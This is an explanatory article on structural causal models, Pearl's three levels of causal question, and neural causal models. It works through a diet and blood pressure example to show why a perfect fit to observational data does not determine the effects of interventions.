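# Neural causal models: what they can represent and what data can teach them

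## What is a structural causal model, and what are the three levels of causal question?

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of how a set of variables get their values. Each variable is the output of a function of some of the other variables and some unobserved random influences. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the framework in a 1995 paper and a 2000 book, *Causality*. Much of causal inference, the study of when data can support conclusions about cause and effect, now uses this framework. In a neural causal model, the functions are neural networks.

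The framework exists because ordinary probability has no notation for changing something. People who eat a lot of vegetables may have lower blood pressure even if vegetables don't affect it, because they may also be younger or richer. A conditional probability such as P(high blood pressure | vegetable diet) describes only the pattern in a survey, while an SCM also describes what would happen if somebody changed people's diets.

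### The parts of the model

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM as four things taken together:

- U, a set of unobserved variables, whose values come from outside the model.
- V, a set of observed variables, which are the ones of interest.
- F, a set of functions, one for each observed variable. The function for a variable is its mechanism. It computes the variable from some of the other observed variables, called its parents, and some of the unobserved ones.
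- P(U), a probability distribution over the unobserved variables.

All the randomness is in P(U). Once every unobserved variable has a value, the mechanisms determine the observed variables one after another. One complete setting of the unobserved variables can be thought of as one person, described by everything about them that matters to the model but that no survey records. The mechanisms must run in order, so no variable can cause itself through a loop. The observed variables here take only finitely many values.

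A small example will serve throughout. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, invented a model of diet and blood pressure, loosely inspired by a 1997 clinical trial of dietary patterns. It has two observed variables. D is 1 for a person on a high-vegetable diet and 0 for a person on a low-vegetable diet. B is 1 for high blood pressure and 0 otherwise. There are four unobserved variables, U_D, U_DB, U_B1 and U_B2, all independent, and each equals 1 with probability 1/4. The mechanisms are:

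D ← (not U_D) and (not U_DB)

B ← (((not D) xor U_B1) or U_DB) xor U_B2

The arrow means "gets the value of", and "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A person eats the high-vegetable diet only if U_D and U_DB are both 0. To work out the person's blood pressure, start from "not D", which is 1 on the low-vegetable diet. If U_B1 is 1, flip that value. If U_DB is 1, set the result to 1 whatever it was before. Finally, if U_B2 is 1, flip the result. (The paper's printed list of inputs to B leaves out U_DB, but the formula needs it, so it belongs in the list.)

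U_DB is the hidden factor that affects both diet and blood pressure. Xia and colleagues suggest that it might represent ethnicity, for example. People with this factor never eat the high-vegetable diet, and their probability of high blood pressure would be 3/4 on either diet. For everyone else, the probability is 5/8 on the low-vegetable diet and 3/8 on the high-vegetable diet.

### Causal graphs and hidden confounding

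Most researchers could never write down formulas like these for a real population, but they may still know which variables influence which. A causal graph records this knowledge. The causal graph of an SCM has a point for each observed variable and a one-way arrow from one variable to another if the first is an input to the second's mechanism. A dashed two-way arrow connects any two variables whose mechanisms share an unobserved input, or whose unobserved inputs are correlated.

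The diet model's graph has two points, D and B, joined by a one-way arrow from D to B and a dashed two-way arrow that stands for U_DB. The dashed arrow marks hidden confounding, an unobserved influence that two or more variables share. An SCM without hidden confounding is called Markovian, and its graph has only one-way arrows.

### Intervening

Pearl represents an action with the do-operator. The expression do(X=x) replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism and P(U) unchanged. In the diet model, do(D=1) replaces the formula for D with "D ← 1", so everyone eats the high-vegetable diet, including the people with the hidden factor, who would never have chosen it. The idea of modelling an action by changing one equation in a system predates Pearl's work, and Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to econometrics in the 1940s. Its physical counterpart is the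 randomised trial, in which a coin toss replaces whatever normally decides a patient's treatment.

Observing that X equals x can be very different from setting X to x. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, where the observer learns only the sum and the difference. Anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. If somebody instead misreports the sum as 2, which amounts to do(sum = 2), the dice don't change, so the chance of a difference of 0 is still 1/6.

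### Seeing, doing and imagining

An SCM gives answers to three levels of question. Level 1 questions are observational and ask which variables are associated. Level 2 questions are interventional and ask what would happen under some action. Level 3 questions are counterfactual and ask what would have happened to particular people had things gone differently. Pearl calls the three levels seeing, doing and imagining. Researchers also call them layers or rungs, and together the Pearl Causal Hierarchy or the ladder of causation.

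The diet model is small enough that we can answer all three kinds of question by counting. Its four unobserved variables have 16 possible settings, which fall into six groups. People in the same group eat the same diet, and their blood pressure responds to diet in the same way. These are the groups in a population of 256 people that matches the model's proportions exactly:

| Hidden factor (U_DB) | Diet the person eats | Blood pressure on the low-vegetable diet | Blood pressure on the high-vegetable diet | People |
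|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low-vegetable | High | High | 48 |
| Yes | Low-vegetable | Normal | Normal | 16 |
| No | Low-vegetable | High | Normal | 30 |
| No | Low-vegetable | Normal | High | 18 |
| No | High-vegetable | High | Normal | 90 |
| No | High-vegetable | Normal | High | 54 |

Nobody in the world of the model has this table. A survey, however large, records only the diet that people do eat and the blood pressure that they do have:

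| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Low-vegetable diet | 34 | 78 |
| High-vegetable diet | 90 | 54 |

These four numbers, each divided by 256, make up all of level 1 for this model. In general, the level 1 probability of an event is the total probability of the settings of the unobserved variables for which the mechanisms produce that event. Of the 144 people who eat the high-vegetable diet, 54 have high blood pressure, so P(B=1 | D=1) = 54/144 = 0.375. Among people who eat the low-vegetable diet, the share is 78/112, or about 0.696.

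Level 2 uses the same sum, but the intervention first replaces a mechanism. The level 2 counterpart of 0.375 is the share of people who would have high blood pressure if everyone ate the high-vegetable diet. We find it by counting everyone marked "High" in the fourth column of the larger table, whatever they eat now. That gives 48 + 18 + 54 = 120 people, so P(B=1 | do(D=1)) = 120/256 = 0.46875. The corresponding figure for the low-vegetable diet is 168/256, or about 0.656. In this model, the high-vegetable diet therefore lowers the rate of high blood pressure by about 19 percentage points, compared with the 32-point difference in the survey.

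A survey can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as exaggerate its size. In another invented model, from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Doctors in that model give the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, so it looks beneficial in the survey even though it is harmful on average.

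A level 3 question concerns the same person in two situations, one real and one imagined. For example, what is the chance that someone who eats the low-vegetable diet and has high blood pressure would still have had high blood pressure on the high-vegetable diet? This is written P(B_{D=1} = 1 | D=0, B=1), where the subscript marks the imagined situation and the facts after the bar are the real ones. To compute it, we first keep only the people who fit those facts, which leaves the 48 and the 30 in the larger table. We then change their diet, hold their unobserved variables fixed, and run the mechanism for B again. The 48 would still have high blood pressure and the 30 would not, so the answer is 48/78, or about 0.615.

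The three rates of high blood pressure on the high-vegetable diet, 0.375, 0.469 and 0.615, differ because the hidden factor is more common in some groups than in others. None of the people who choose the diet have the factor, so their rate is low. A quarter of the whole population has it, and the diet does not help them, so the rate for everyone is higher. Among low-vegetable eaters with high blood pressure, 48 out of 78 have the factor, and these are exactly the people who would still have high blood pressure if they changed diet.

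### Which levels data can reach

A model that answers level 3 questions also answers those at levels 1 and 2, but not the other way round. In *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl explains that level 3 goes beyond level 2 because nobody can re-run a trial on people who have already taken a drug and see how they do without it. Random sampling of a population gives level 1 data, and a randomised trial gives level 2 data on whatever the trial varied.

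The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less sharp than it once seemed. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, describe work showing that counterfactual randomisation can sample some level 3 quantities. One of these is the rate of an outcome under one diet among people who would naturally follow another. In the diet model, that rate is 66/112, or about 0.589, for low-vegetable eaters moved to the high-vegetable diet. The 48/78 can't be sampled this way, because it depends on what the same person's blood pressure would be on both diets.

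Some writers have doubted that all three levels are meaningful, including the statistician Philip Dawid, who questioned counterfactuals in 2000. Bareinboim and colleagues hold that anyone who accepts that an SCM can represent a domain has accepted all three levels, because the SCM fixes an answer to every question at each level. This seems right, but it will not persuade a reader who doubts that fixed mechanisms of this sort produce the data.

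### Universal approximation and a tempting inference

In practice, researchers don't know the SCM. They usually have only level 1 data, and a natural idea is to train a neural network on it to infer the rest.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In its simplest form, it has a row of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed curve called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the data.

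In 1989 George Cybenko proved that networks of this simple form are universal approximators. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network φ with a single row of units satisfies |f(x) − φ(x)| < ε at every point x of the region. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, explains why intuitively. Cybenko used an S-shaped activation function, which becomes almost a step when the weights are large enough. The difference between two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights, side by side, can approximate any continuous function. Later authors extended the result to every common activation function and to deeper networks.

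Halverson notes that the theorem doesn't specify how many units a given accuracy takes or how to find the right weights. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network trained on finite data will do well on new cases. But bigger networks, better training and more data seem like they could ease these practical problems.

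Whether neural networks trained on data from an SCM can predict the effects of actions depends on whether any other set of mechanisms could produce the same data. Xia and colleagues open their paper with the tempting inference that, because an SCM's mechanisms are functions and neural networks can approximate any function, a large enough collection of networks trained on enough data should learn the SCM and so predict those effects. For the diet model, this would mean that networks trained to reproduce the survey's 34, 78, 90 and 54 exactly would also give 120/256 for do(D=1) and 48/78 for the counterfactual.

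## How is a neural causal model built, and can it represent any causal model?

Networks trained on the diet survey can give the right answer for do(D=1) only if some set of networks gives that answer. Xia and colleagues proved that such a set exists for every SCM whose observed variables take finitely many values, including the diet model. Their proof shows how to build the networks from the SCM.

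### The definition

A neural causal model (NCM) is an SCM in which the mechanism for each observed variable is a feedforward neural network and the unobserved variables, or noise, are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a feedforward network, signals pass from the inputs through one or more layers of units to the output, without loops.

The network for each variable takes the variable's parents and some of the random numbers as inputs. Xia and colleagues attach each random number to a set of observed variables, and the network for every variable in the set receives it. An NCM represents hidden confounding with numbers attached to more than one variable. For example, a number attached to both D and B goes to both networks, so it can make diet and blood pressure vary together even if neither affects the other.

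An NCM for the diet example can look like this, where Û is one random number that both networks receive, and θ_D and θ_B are the networks' weights:

D ← f_D(Û; θ_D)

B ← f_B(D, Û; θ_B)

To carry out do(D=1), we disconnect the network for D and feed the value 1 into the network for B instead.

Every NCM is an SCM, so it determines the answer to every question at all three levels. Most SCMs are not NCMs. For example, the original diet model is not an NCM because its unobserved variables are 0s and 1s and its mechanisms are logical formulas. The mechanisms and noise distribution of a general SCM can be almost anything, but the noise in an NCM always has the same distribution, so once we have decided which inputs go to which network, training only adjusts the weights.

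### What the theorem claims

Two SCMs match at a level if they give exactly the same distributions at that level. By the representation theorem of Xia and colleagues, every SCM over finite discrete variables has an NCM that matches it at level 3, and therefore at levels 1 and 2.

The representation theorem doesn't follow from universal approximation, because Cybenko's theorem is about continuous functions of numbers and allows a small error. The mechanisms of an SCM can take any kind of unobserved input, such as a person's whole genome and life history, and the representation must be exact. The proof avoids both difficulties because the observed variables have finitely many values.

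### Replacing the noise with a choice among functions

Once all the unobserved inputs of a mechanism are fixed, the variable is a function of its parents. When the variables take finitely many values, there are only finitely many such functions, so the noise, however complicated, only determines which function from a finite list applies.

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a paper first published in 1994, explain the idea with a party. Whether Ann goes influences whether Bob goes. Bob may also be ill, or angry with Ann, or his parents may have grounded him, and the list of such influences could go on forever. But they can only add up to one of four patterns:

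- Bob stays away whatever Ann does.
- He goes exactly when she goes.
- He goes exactly when she doesn't.
- He goes whatever she does.

Balke and Pearl replace the whole list of influences with one variable that records which pattern applies. They call it a response-function variable.

Xia and colleagues do this for every variable at once, and the result is the canonical model of the SCM. It has one unobserved variable R_V for each observed variable V. The value of R_V is the number of a function on V's list, and the mechanism for V applies that function to V's parents. The joint probability that R_1 = r_1, R_2 = r_2 and so on is the probability that the noise in the original SCM makes the first variable use function r_1, the second function r_2 and so on.

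The canonical model matches the original SCM at all three levels. If two settings of the original noise pick the same function for every variable, they give the same values for all the variables, with or without an intervention. The canonical model groups such settings together. Every probability in an SCM is a sum over settings of the noise, so grouping the terms doesn't change the result.

In the diet model, D has no observed parents, so its only functions are the constants 0 and 1. We can number them R_D = 0 and R_D = 1. B has one binary parent, so it has four functions, like Bob:

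- R_B = 0: normal blood pressure on either diet.
- R_B = 1: high blood pressure only on the high-vegetable diet.
- R_B = 2: high blood pressure only on the low-vegetable diet.
- R_B = 3: high blood pressure on either diet.

R_D and R_B have eight possible combinations, and the six with positive probability are the six groups of people in the earlier table. The hidden factor U_DB is no longer a separate variable, but its effect remains in the dependence between R_D and R_B. Of the 256 people, 144 eat the high-vegetable diet and 48 would have high blood pressure whichever diet they ate. If R_D and R_B were independent, 27 people would be in both groups, but nobody is.

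Some outcomes may be a matter of chance even when every influence is fixed. The canonical model moves all of this chance out of the mechanisms and into the noise, so each person has a definite response even to the diet they never eat. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that this method assumes one of the possible canonical models is the true one. The representation theorem holds even if such chance exists, because it only concerns systems that are SCMs, but it doesn't show that people's blood pressure is such a system.

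### Turning uniform noise into that choice

An NCM has to produce R_D and R_B from a random number between 0 and 1. To do this, Xia and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each combination of values, and make each interval as long as the combination is probable. A uniform random number falls into an interval with a probability equal to the interval's length. These are the intervals for the diet model:

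| Û, in 256ths | R_D | R_B | Diet the person eats | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | 0 | 0 | Low-vegetable | Normal on either diet |
| 16 to 34 | 0 | 1 | Low-vegetable | High only on the high-vegetable diet |
| 34 to 64 | 0 | 2 | Low-vegetable | High only on the low-vegetable diet |
| 64 to 112 | 0 | 3 | Low-vegetable | High on either diet |
| 112 to 166 | 1 | 1 | High-vegetable | High only on the high-vegetable diet |
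| 166 to 256 | 1 | 2 | High-vegetable | High only on the low-vegetable diet |

The networks in the proof use a step activation function. A unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs plus its constant is at least zero, and outputs 0 otherwise. A unit with weight 1 and constant −16/256 therefore outputs 1 exactly when Û is at least 16/256. The network detects the interval from 16/256 to 34/256 by checking that Û is at least 16/256 but not at least 34/256.

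### Building the functions from logic gates

To combine checks like these, the network needs "and" and "not". A single step unit can compute each of them, and "or" as well. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, then:

- NOT x = step(−x)
- OR(x_1, ..., x_n) = step(x_1 + ... + x_n − 1)
- AND(x_1, ..., x_n) = step(x_1 + ... + x_n − n)

For example, AND of two inputs subtracts 2 from their sum, and the result reaches zero only if both inputs are 1.

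These three gates are enough for any function with binary inputs and a binary output. We list the input combinations for which the output should be 1, build an AND gate for each that outputs 1 only for that combination, and join the gates with an OR gate. If a variable has more than two values, the network first uses one unit for each value, which outputs 1 if the variable has that value. A final weighted sum without a step turns the units' outputs back into a number. So a step network can compute any function between finite sets exactly, which is why the theorem doesn't need an error term.

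In the diet model, let I_1 to I_6 be the outputs of the units that detect the six intervals, in the order of the table. Exactly one of them is 1. The networks then compute:

D = I_5 + I_6

R_B = 1·I_2 + 2·I_3 + 3·I_4 + 1·I_5 + 2·I_6

B = (R_B is 1 and D) or (R_B is 2 and not D) or (R_B is 3)

The intervals with D = 1 are adjacent, so D could be computed by a simpler network, with a single unit that checks whether Û is at least 112/256.

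The network for B takes D as an input, although it could compute the person's diet from Û alone. If it did, the model would still reproduce the survey perfectly, but do(D=1) would have no effect on B because the network's output would no longer depend on its input D.

### Checking the three answers

Suppose Û is 0.2, or about 51/256. This falls in the third interval, so the simulated person eats the low-vegetable diet and has high blood pressure. If we set D to 1 and keep Û at 0.2, the person's blood pressure becomes normal, which is the answer to a level 3 question about that person.

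We can find the three probabilities from the previous section by adding up intervals:

- At level 1, P(B=1 | D=1) is the fifth interval's share of the last two, which is 54/144 = 0.375.
- At level 2, do(D=1) gives high blood pressure in the second, fourth and fifth intervals. The total is (18 + 48 + 54)/256 = 120/256, or 0.46875.
- At level 3, the answer is the fourth interval's share of the third and fourth, which is 48/78, or about 0.615.

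All three probabilities agree with the original model, and so does every other probability, because each of the six intervals is the same size as its matching group and the people in it respond in the same way.

### One random number for everything

In the general proof, all the networks share a single random number, however many variables there are. The NCM can therefore have a very different causal graph from the SCM it matches. If an SCM has ten variables and no hidden confounding, its NCM still has a dashed arrow between every pair of variables. The distributions match because the networks can divide the shared number's range into intervals that make the R variables independent.

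A researcher who knows the causal graph would want an NCM that respects it, so the canonical model has to keep the graph too, which is harder to prove. Balke and Pearl dealt with the graph of a randomised trial in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended the result to every causal graph by showing that unobserved variables with finitely many values are always enough to reproduce all three levels without changing the graph.

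They also gave a number of values that is enough for each unobserved variable. To find it, we multiply together the numbers of response functions of all the observed variables that a chain of hidden confounding links to that unobserved variable. Suppose that Z affects X and X affects Y, that all three are binary, and that hidden confounding links them all. Then Z has 2 response functions and X and Y have 4 each, so 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values are enough.

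*Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022) combines this result with the interval-cutting network to show that NCMs built to follow a causal graph can still match any SCM with that graph at level 3. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses the same steps for causal models of linked objects, such as the records in a database.

The idea is also useful for testing causal methods. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates random SCMs, so that researchers can compare a method's answers with the true ones. For discrete variables, the program divides the noise into regions and gives each region its own function from parents to child. The paper proves that, if the mechanisms are rich enough, every SCM of the kind the user asks for has some chance of appearing, though some may be much less likely than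 others.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't limit the size of the networks. A binary variable with k binary parents has 2^(2^k) response functions, because the parents have 2^k combinations of values and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each of them:

| Binary parents | Response functions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 |

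The construction needs an interval for every combination of response functions that has a positive probability. A single variable with six binary parents can need up to 2^64 intervals, about 18 billion billion. Many SCMs need far fewer. The diet model's unobserved variables have only 16 settings, so it can't need more than 16 intervals, and it needs six. But someone who doesn't know the SCM can't tell how many it needs.

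The networks in the proof are also unsuitable for training because they use step functions. The usual training method reduces the error by making small changes to the weights, using the slope of the error to choose each change. A step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so there is no slope to use. Xia and colleagues instead train networks with a smooth activation function and an extra source of noise.

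More importantly, the theorem doesn't show how to find the right weights from data. The construction above took its interval lengths from the table of six groups, but the survey gives only some sums of those lengths. For example, it gives the combined length of the third and fourth intervals, 78, but not the separate lengths, 30 and 48.

Even with the right weights, an NCM can take a long time to compute an answer. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *A Taxonomy for Inference in Causal Model Families*, proved that finding the exact probability of an event in an SCM with adjustable mechanisms, such as an NCM, is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows of such a method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an SCM. Each unknown in the puzzle becomes a coin toss, each condition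 becomes a mechanism that checks it, and a final variable is 1 if all the conditions hold. The probability that this variable is 1 is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Zečević and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect much real-world use from models of this kind. This seems too strong, because it is easy to run an NCM forwards and count the results. Ten thousand runs of the diet NCM would usually give P(B=1 | do(D=1)) to within about one percentage point. Counting fails for very rare events, such as X=1 in a puzzle with 50 unknowns and one solution, which happens about once in 10^15 runs. It also needs many runs for counterfactual questions about people with a rare combination of characteristics, because few runs produce such people.

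### Other kinds of noise and other functions

Uniform noise and step networks are convenient choices, and Xia and colleagues also prove a general version of the theorem. It requires two properties:

- Each unobserved variable has a probability density, so that its probability is spread over a continuous range and no single value has a positive probability.
- For every function from the real numbers to a countable set of numbers, some choice of parameters makes the mechanism equal to that function.

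The density lets us convert the noise to uniform noise. For example, if Û has a bell-shaped distribution, we replace each value with the probability of getting a smaller one, and the result is uniform between 0 and 1. The rest of the proof works as before.

The requirement on functions, read literally, is stronger than necessary. It includes the function that is 1 for every fraction and 0 for every other number, which no ordinary network can compute. The proof only uses functions that are constant on each of a finite number of intervals, and step networks can compute all of these. A network with a continuous activation function can't jump from 0 to 1, so it needs a final step that rounds its output to get an exact match.

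The theorem doesn't cover continuous observed variables such as blood pressure. They have infinitely many response functions, so the proof can't begin with a finite list of them.

### Why ordinary generative models stop at level 1

Xia and colleagues call a class of models expressive at a level if, for every SCM, some model in the class matches it at that level. NCMs are expressive at level 3. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, are usually expressive only at level 1.

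One well-known kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random noise into artificial examples, another learns to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. A normalizing flow is a network that reshapes simple noise into the distribution of the data through reversible steps. Mathematicians have proved that normalizing flows can fit any distribution of data, and Xia and colleagues report a common belief that GANs can too.

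Suppose we train a GAN to turn random noise into pairs of values for D and B that match the diet survey perfectly. It produces both values at once, and no part of it is the mechanism for D, so there is nothing for do(D=1) to replace. Keeping only the pairs in which D is 1 gives a rate of high blood pressure of 0.375, which is the level 1 answer. Changing D to 1 in every pair and leaving B alone gives 132/256, or about 0.516, but this assumes that diet has no effect on blood pressure. The true rate under do(D=1) is 0.469, and the GAN has no definition of an intervention that would lead to it.

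CausalGAN arranges its generating network according to a causal graph that the user supplies. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) describes it as able to reproduce both observational and interventional distributions under idealised conditions. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) explains how a normalizing flow can also carry out interventions if the user supplies the causal graph and there is no hidden confounding. The flow's noise then corresponds to the SCM's noise, and the flow performs an intervention by changing the distribution of that noise.

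A model can answer questions at a level without being expressive there. Zečević and colleagues sort model families by the highest level of question they can answer, with GANs at level 1, CausalGAN at level 2, and both NCMs and deep SCMs, an earlier neural version of SCMs, at level 3. But Xia and colleagues note that earlier work on SCMs with neural mechanisms broadly assumes no hidden confounding. In a model with an arrow from D to B and no hidden confounding, the answer for do(D=1) is the same as the survey's 0.375. Such a model can answer the question but can't match the diet model at both levels 1 and 2. Xia's 2026 doctoral dissertation, *Causal Generative Modeling*, lists the ability to handle hidden confounding among the ways in which NCMs generalise earlier causal generative models.

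We could also make a class of models expressive at level 2 in a crude way, by training a separate generative model for every possible intervention. Xia and colleagues describe this approach to show how impractical it is. Ten binary variables would require 3^10 = 59,049 models, because each variable can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. The models also share nothing, so in the diet example, we could train the no-intervention model on the survey and the model for do(D=1) could still give any rate of high blood pressure.

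## Why does a perfect fit to observational data not reveal the effects of interventions?

Many NCMs reproduce the diet survey exactly but predict different outcomes if everyone ate the high-vegetable diet. Xia and colleagues built four of them to show how large the differences can be.

### Four networks for one survey

Each of the four NCMs has two independent random numbers, Û_D and Û_B. In three of them, a simulated person eats the low-vegetable diet if Û_D is below 112/256 and the high-vegetable diet otherwise, which matches the survey's split of 112 to 144 people.

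The unconfounded NCM computes blood pressure from the diet and Û_B. On the low-vegetable diet, blood pressure is high if Û_B is at least 34/112, and on the high-vegetable diet, it is high if Û_B is at least 90/144. These cut-offs reproduce the survey's rate of high blood pressure for each diet. Û_B is independent of diet, so when do(D=1) puts everyone on the high-vegetable diet, the model's rate is the survey's rate for that diet, 54/144 = 0.375.

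The reversed NCM has an arrow from B to D. Its network for B takes only Û_B as input and assigns high blood pressure to 132 of 256 people, as in the survey. Its network for D then assigns the high-vegetable diet to 90 of the 124 people with normal blood pressure and 54 of the 132 with high blood pressure. Because diet is not an input to the network for B, do(D=1) leaves the rate of high blood pressure at 132/256, or about 0.516.

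In the maximising and minimising NCMs, the network for B receives Û_D as well as D and Û_B, which creates hidden confounding. An intervention on D leaves Û_D unchanged, so Û_D still identifies the 112 people who would have eaten the low-vegetable diet without the intervention. If they switch to the high-vegetable diet, the maximising NCM predicts high blood pressure for all of them and the minimising NCM for none. The survey can't distinguish the two models because none of these people ate the high-vegetable diet in it. The rate of high blood pressure under do(D=1) is 166/256, or about 0.648, in the maximising NCM and 54/256, or about 0.211, in the minimising NCM.

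The same networks also give a rate for do(D=0), so we can compare the effect of the diet in all four with the original diet model:

| Model | Low-vegetable eaters who would have high blood pressure on the high-vegetable diet (out of 112) | Rate under do(D=0) | Rate under do(D=1) | Effect of the high-vegetable diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diet model | 66 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 19 points lower |
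| Unconfounded | 42 | 0.696 | 0.375 | 32 points lower |
| Reversed | 78 | 0.516 | 0.516 | None |
| Maximising | 112 | 0.305 | 0.648 | 34 points higher |
| Minimising | 0 | 0.305 | 0.211 | 9 points lower |

A researcher using the unconfounded NCM would recommend vegetables but overestimate their benefit. One using the minimising NCM would also recommend them, but would expect only half the true benefit. One using the reversed NCM would tell people that diet makes no difference to their blood pressure, and one using the maximising NCM would advise people against eating vegetables.

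The disagreement comes entirely from the 112 low-vegetable eaters. The other 144 people already eat the high-vegetable diet, so do(D=1) changes nothing for them, and 54 of them have high blood pressure in every model that fits the survey. If k of the 112 would have high blood pressure after switching, the rate under do(D=1) is (54 + k)/256. The survey contains no information about k, so an NCM can fit the survey perfectly with any value of k from 0 to 112.

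### Why training cannot choose

Training scores a network by how well it reproduces the data, and all four NCMs have the same perfect score. A larger survey would only measure the same four proportions more precisely, and a larger network could still represent all four models equally well. The model that training produces depends on things unrelated to diet, such as the starting weights and which inputs go to which network.

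*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives a short argument that no procedure can determine the correct effect of an intervention from an observational distribution alone. Suppose one could. For the diet survey, it would have to return 0.375 if the real world worked like the unconfounded NCM and 0.516 if it worked like the reversed NCM. But its input is the same table in both cases, so it can't be correct in both.

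Xia and colleagues saw the same problem in simulations. They trained an ordinary generative model, with no causal graph, on data from four SCMs, and used its P(y | x) as the estimate of P(y | do(x)). With more samples, the model fit the observational data better, but its estimate of the causal effect was still wrong for three of the four SCMs. In the fourth, P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)).

### The causal hierarchy theorem

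In nearly every SCM, as in the survey, observational data alone do not determine the effects of all interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this result, which they call the causal hierarchy theorem.

Let T be the true SCM. A higher level collapses to a lower one for T if every SCM that matches T at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. For example, if level 2 collapsed to level 1, observational data would determine the effect of every intervention. By the causal hierarchy theorem, the SCMs for which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, so a collapse almost never happens.

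Bareinboim and colleagues connect the theorem to an older motto of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". They stress that no amount of data or computing time can overcome the limit the theorem describes. But scientists who already know the mechanisms, as they may in Newtonian physics or parts of molecular biology, can simulate an intervention directly, without inferring anything from a survey.

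NCMs are only a small part of all SCMs, so we might hope that a researcher who considers only NCMs would face fewer rivals and less disagreement. Xia and colleagues proved that this doesn't help. Their neural causal hierarchy theorem is the same statement with NCMs as the rivals, and it follows from the representation theorem in two steps:

- Suppose that a level collapses for T when the rivals are all SCMs. Every NCM is an SCM, so the NCMs that match T at the lower level also match it at the higher one. The level collapses for NCMs too.
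- Suppose that it doesn't collapse. Then some SCM matches T at the lower level but not at the higher one. By the representation theorem, some NCM matches this SCM at all three levels. The NCM therefore also matches T at the lower level but not at the higher one, so the level doesn't collapse for NCMs either.

A collapse therefore happens for the same true SCMs whether the rivals are SCMs or NCMs, so if the set of these SCMs has measure zero in one case, it also does in the other.

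A perfect fit does not reveal the effects of interventions because NCMs can represent so many causal models. The representation theorem guarantees that some NCM fits the survey and gives the right answer for do(D=1). But if an SCM fits the survey and gives a wrong answer, the theorem also guarantees an NCM that fits the survey and gives the same wrong answer.

A less expressive class of networks may seem to do better. For instance, every NCM that has an arrow from D to B, has no hidden confounding and fits the survey gives 0.375, which is wrong. A researcher who trained a hundred of these networks from different starting weights would get 0.375 every time and could take the agreement as evidence. But the networks agree because the researcher excluded hidden confounding before training.

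### What "almost never" means

Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line drawn across a square has no area, so it is a set of measure zero in the square. A point chosen at random in the square has probability zero of landing on the line, even though the line contains infinitely many points.

To apply this to SCMs, we need to represent each SCM as a point in some space. In the theorem, SCMs that match at level 3 are the same point. For models of diet and blood pressure in which B doesn't affect D, we can use the response functions from the previous section. Such a model has eight probabilities, one for each combination of R_D and R_B. They add up to 1, so any seven determine the eighth, and each model is a point in a seven-dimensional region.

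Ibeling and Icard proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that, without assumptions, level 2 never collapses to level 1, which strengthens "almost never" to "never" for the step from observation to intervention. The maximising and minimising NCMs show why. Take any two binary variables X and Y in any SCM, and choose a value x that X doesn't always have. We can build two models that use one shared random number to reproduce all the observational data. If an intervention sets X to x for people who would naturally have had the other value, one model makes Y equal to 1 for all of them and the other makes it 0. Nobody in the observational data is in this situation, so both models fit perfectly but disagree about do(X=x).

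Exceptions exist only for the step from level 2 to level 3. For example, if an SCM has no randomness, every experiment has only one possible result. All individuals then respond the same way, so we know what each one would do in every experiment.

Models can also be plausible even if they form a set of measure zero. A diet model of the kind described above has no hidden confounding if R_D and R_B are independent. Four numbers then describe it, one for R_D and three for R_B. These models form a four-dimensional surface in a seven-dimensional region, so they have measure zero, just as a line has no area. But a researcher who assigns diets by coin toss and makes sure people follow them knows that the resulting model lies on this surface.

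Much causal knowledge consists of exact statements that one thing has no influence on another, and such a statement usually holds only in a set of models with measure zero. The theorem is therefore no argument against relying on this knowledge, but it does mean that someone who has only the survey must get it from another source.

### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Whether a set has measure zero can depend on the measure, and some critics object to using measures this way for statistical questions. Ibeling and Icard therefore proved a topological version of the theorem, which needs only a notion of which models are near each other.

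In their version, the exceptions form a meager set. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set completely. A meager set is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. The fractions on the number line form a meager set, even though there is one between any two numbers, because each fraction is a single point and we can list them all.

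Ibeling and Icard proved that the SCMs whose interventional (level 2) distributions determine all their counterfactual (level 3) distributions form a meager set. This result also has a consequence for causal assumptions in general, because of a link between topology and statistical tests.

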